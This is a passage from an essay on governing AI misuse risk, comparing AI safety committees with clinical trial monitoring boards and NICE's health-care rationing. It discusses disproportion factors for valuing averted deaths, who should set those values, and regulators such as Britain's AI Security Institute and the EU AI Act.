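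Monitoring boards generally can't halt a trial. They make recommendations, and the sponsor decides. But a sponsor that continues against its board's advice has to justify itself to ethics committees and regulators, which gives the advice force. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also only makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can overrule it without telling anyone. A company that wanted its advisers to have more influence could promise to publish every case in which it rejected their advice, leaving out technical details if necessary. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems told CBS News of "a trade off" between keeping the model within its authorisation and keeping it from giving up too easily. A committee could routinely publish this kind of reasoning, including how much weight it gave each consideration and any dissent.

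A committee also has to revisit its decisions. The hormone trial's board kept to its schedule through ten reviews. A misuse committee should have at least a schedule, since a new jailbreak can undo a good decision within a week. OpenAI undertook to review its framework at least once a year and to extend it before any model reached the Critical level. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August 2026, when Astra was close to that level in cyberattacks, the text was 16 months old and OpenAI was only then preparing a new version.

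Finally, the members need to know what to do when the evidence does not settle the matter, as it usually won't. Take the earlier example of a filter that blocks research worth 20 lives a year. It prevents 40 deaths if the model is dangerous and 4 if it is not. Requiring the filter gains 20 lives in the first case and loses 16 in the second, so a committee that counts all lives equally should require it if the probability $p$ that the model is dangerous satisfies

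$$p > \frac{16}{16+20} \approx 0.44.$$

Two members who put the probability at 40% and 50% will disagree, and neither can show the other is wrong on the available evidence. If the committee has adopted a disproportion factor of 3, as ALARP might require, each death prevented counts as three. The filter then gains 100 or loses 8, so the probability needed to justify it drops to about 7%, and both members vote for it.

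The factor determines in advance who loses when the committee is ignorant, and in that sense it is a small fixed limit inside the optimisation, though it doesn't make the committee better informed. A sensible rule might also depend on whether the developer can reverse the decision. After a split vote on a hosted model, the developer could launch with the stricter filter and review it after three months, but a split vote on releasing weights would have to block the release, because released weights can't be recalled.

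### Who may put a price on lives

Even a perfectly run committee could be the wrong body to choose the factor. Companies know their models best and can act within days, and OpenAI's directors, at least, have a formal duty to ignore profit in safety decisions. But when a company misjudges the trade-off in its own favour, strangers bear the consequences, which is Khlaaf and West's main complaint.

Independent experts have no product to sell, and their training helps them estimate the probabilities, though less than one might hope, given how badly virologists predicted the results of the Active Site trial. A virologist has no more authority than anyone else to decide how many blocked research projects are worth one averted death, and may have less, because virologists benefit from the research.

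That leaves public bodies, which can claim to speak for the people at risk. Even OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, think society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, rather than developers alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They were discussing limits on capability and worried mainly about loss of control, but the principle would apply to misuse as well. Their proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

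Health care offers a way to divide the work. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin noticed in the 1990s that people who disagree about how to ration treatment may still accept a decision made by a fair process. They set four conditions for such a process: the reasons for a decision are public, fair-minded people would consider those reasons relevant, the decision can be appealed or revised, and the first three conditions are enforced. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) drew on their work. It long used a published range of £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of healthy life, consulted a council of ordinary citizens about values, and left committees of specialists to apply the range to particular drugs. Manufacturers and patient groups could appeal.

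An AI regulator could split the task similarly. A legislature or public body would choose the value of an averted death, the disproportion factor and any ceiling. The developer would supply the evidence for each model, and a committee would apply the chosen figures and publish its reasons. The developer could no longer adjust the value of an averted death to suit a launch, and the experts would no longer have to pretend that setting it was a technical matter.

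The analogy is imperfect because NICE's decisions mostly affect patients who live under the government that set the rules, while an attacker can use an American model to kill people in a country whose citizens had no say in the American committee's choices. Public bodies can also change course abruptly. The order on pathogen research, for example, came the day before a policy that had taken years to write came into force. An optimist about company committees could reasonably say that the Long-Term Benefit Trust is at least harder to replace after an election.

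Few public bodies can currently discipline the trade-off. Britain's AI Security Institute is perhaps the most experienced, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) stated that the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps to fill, including the definition of acceptable risks and a "power to stop". The European Commission already has a power to halt that most review committees lack. Under the AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. But under the Code of Practice, the developer still chooses what level of risk is acceptable.
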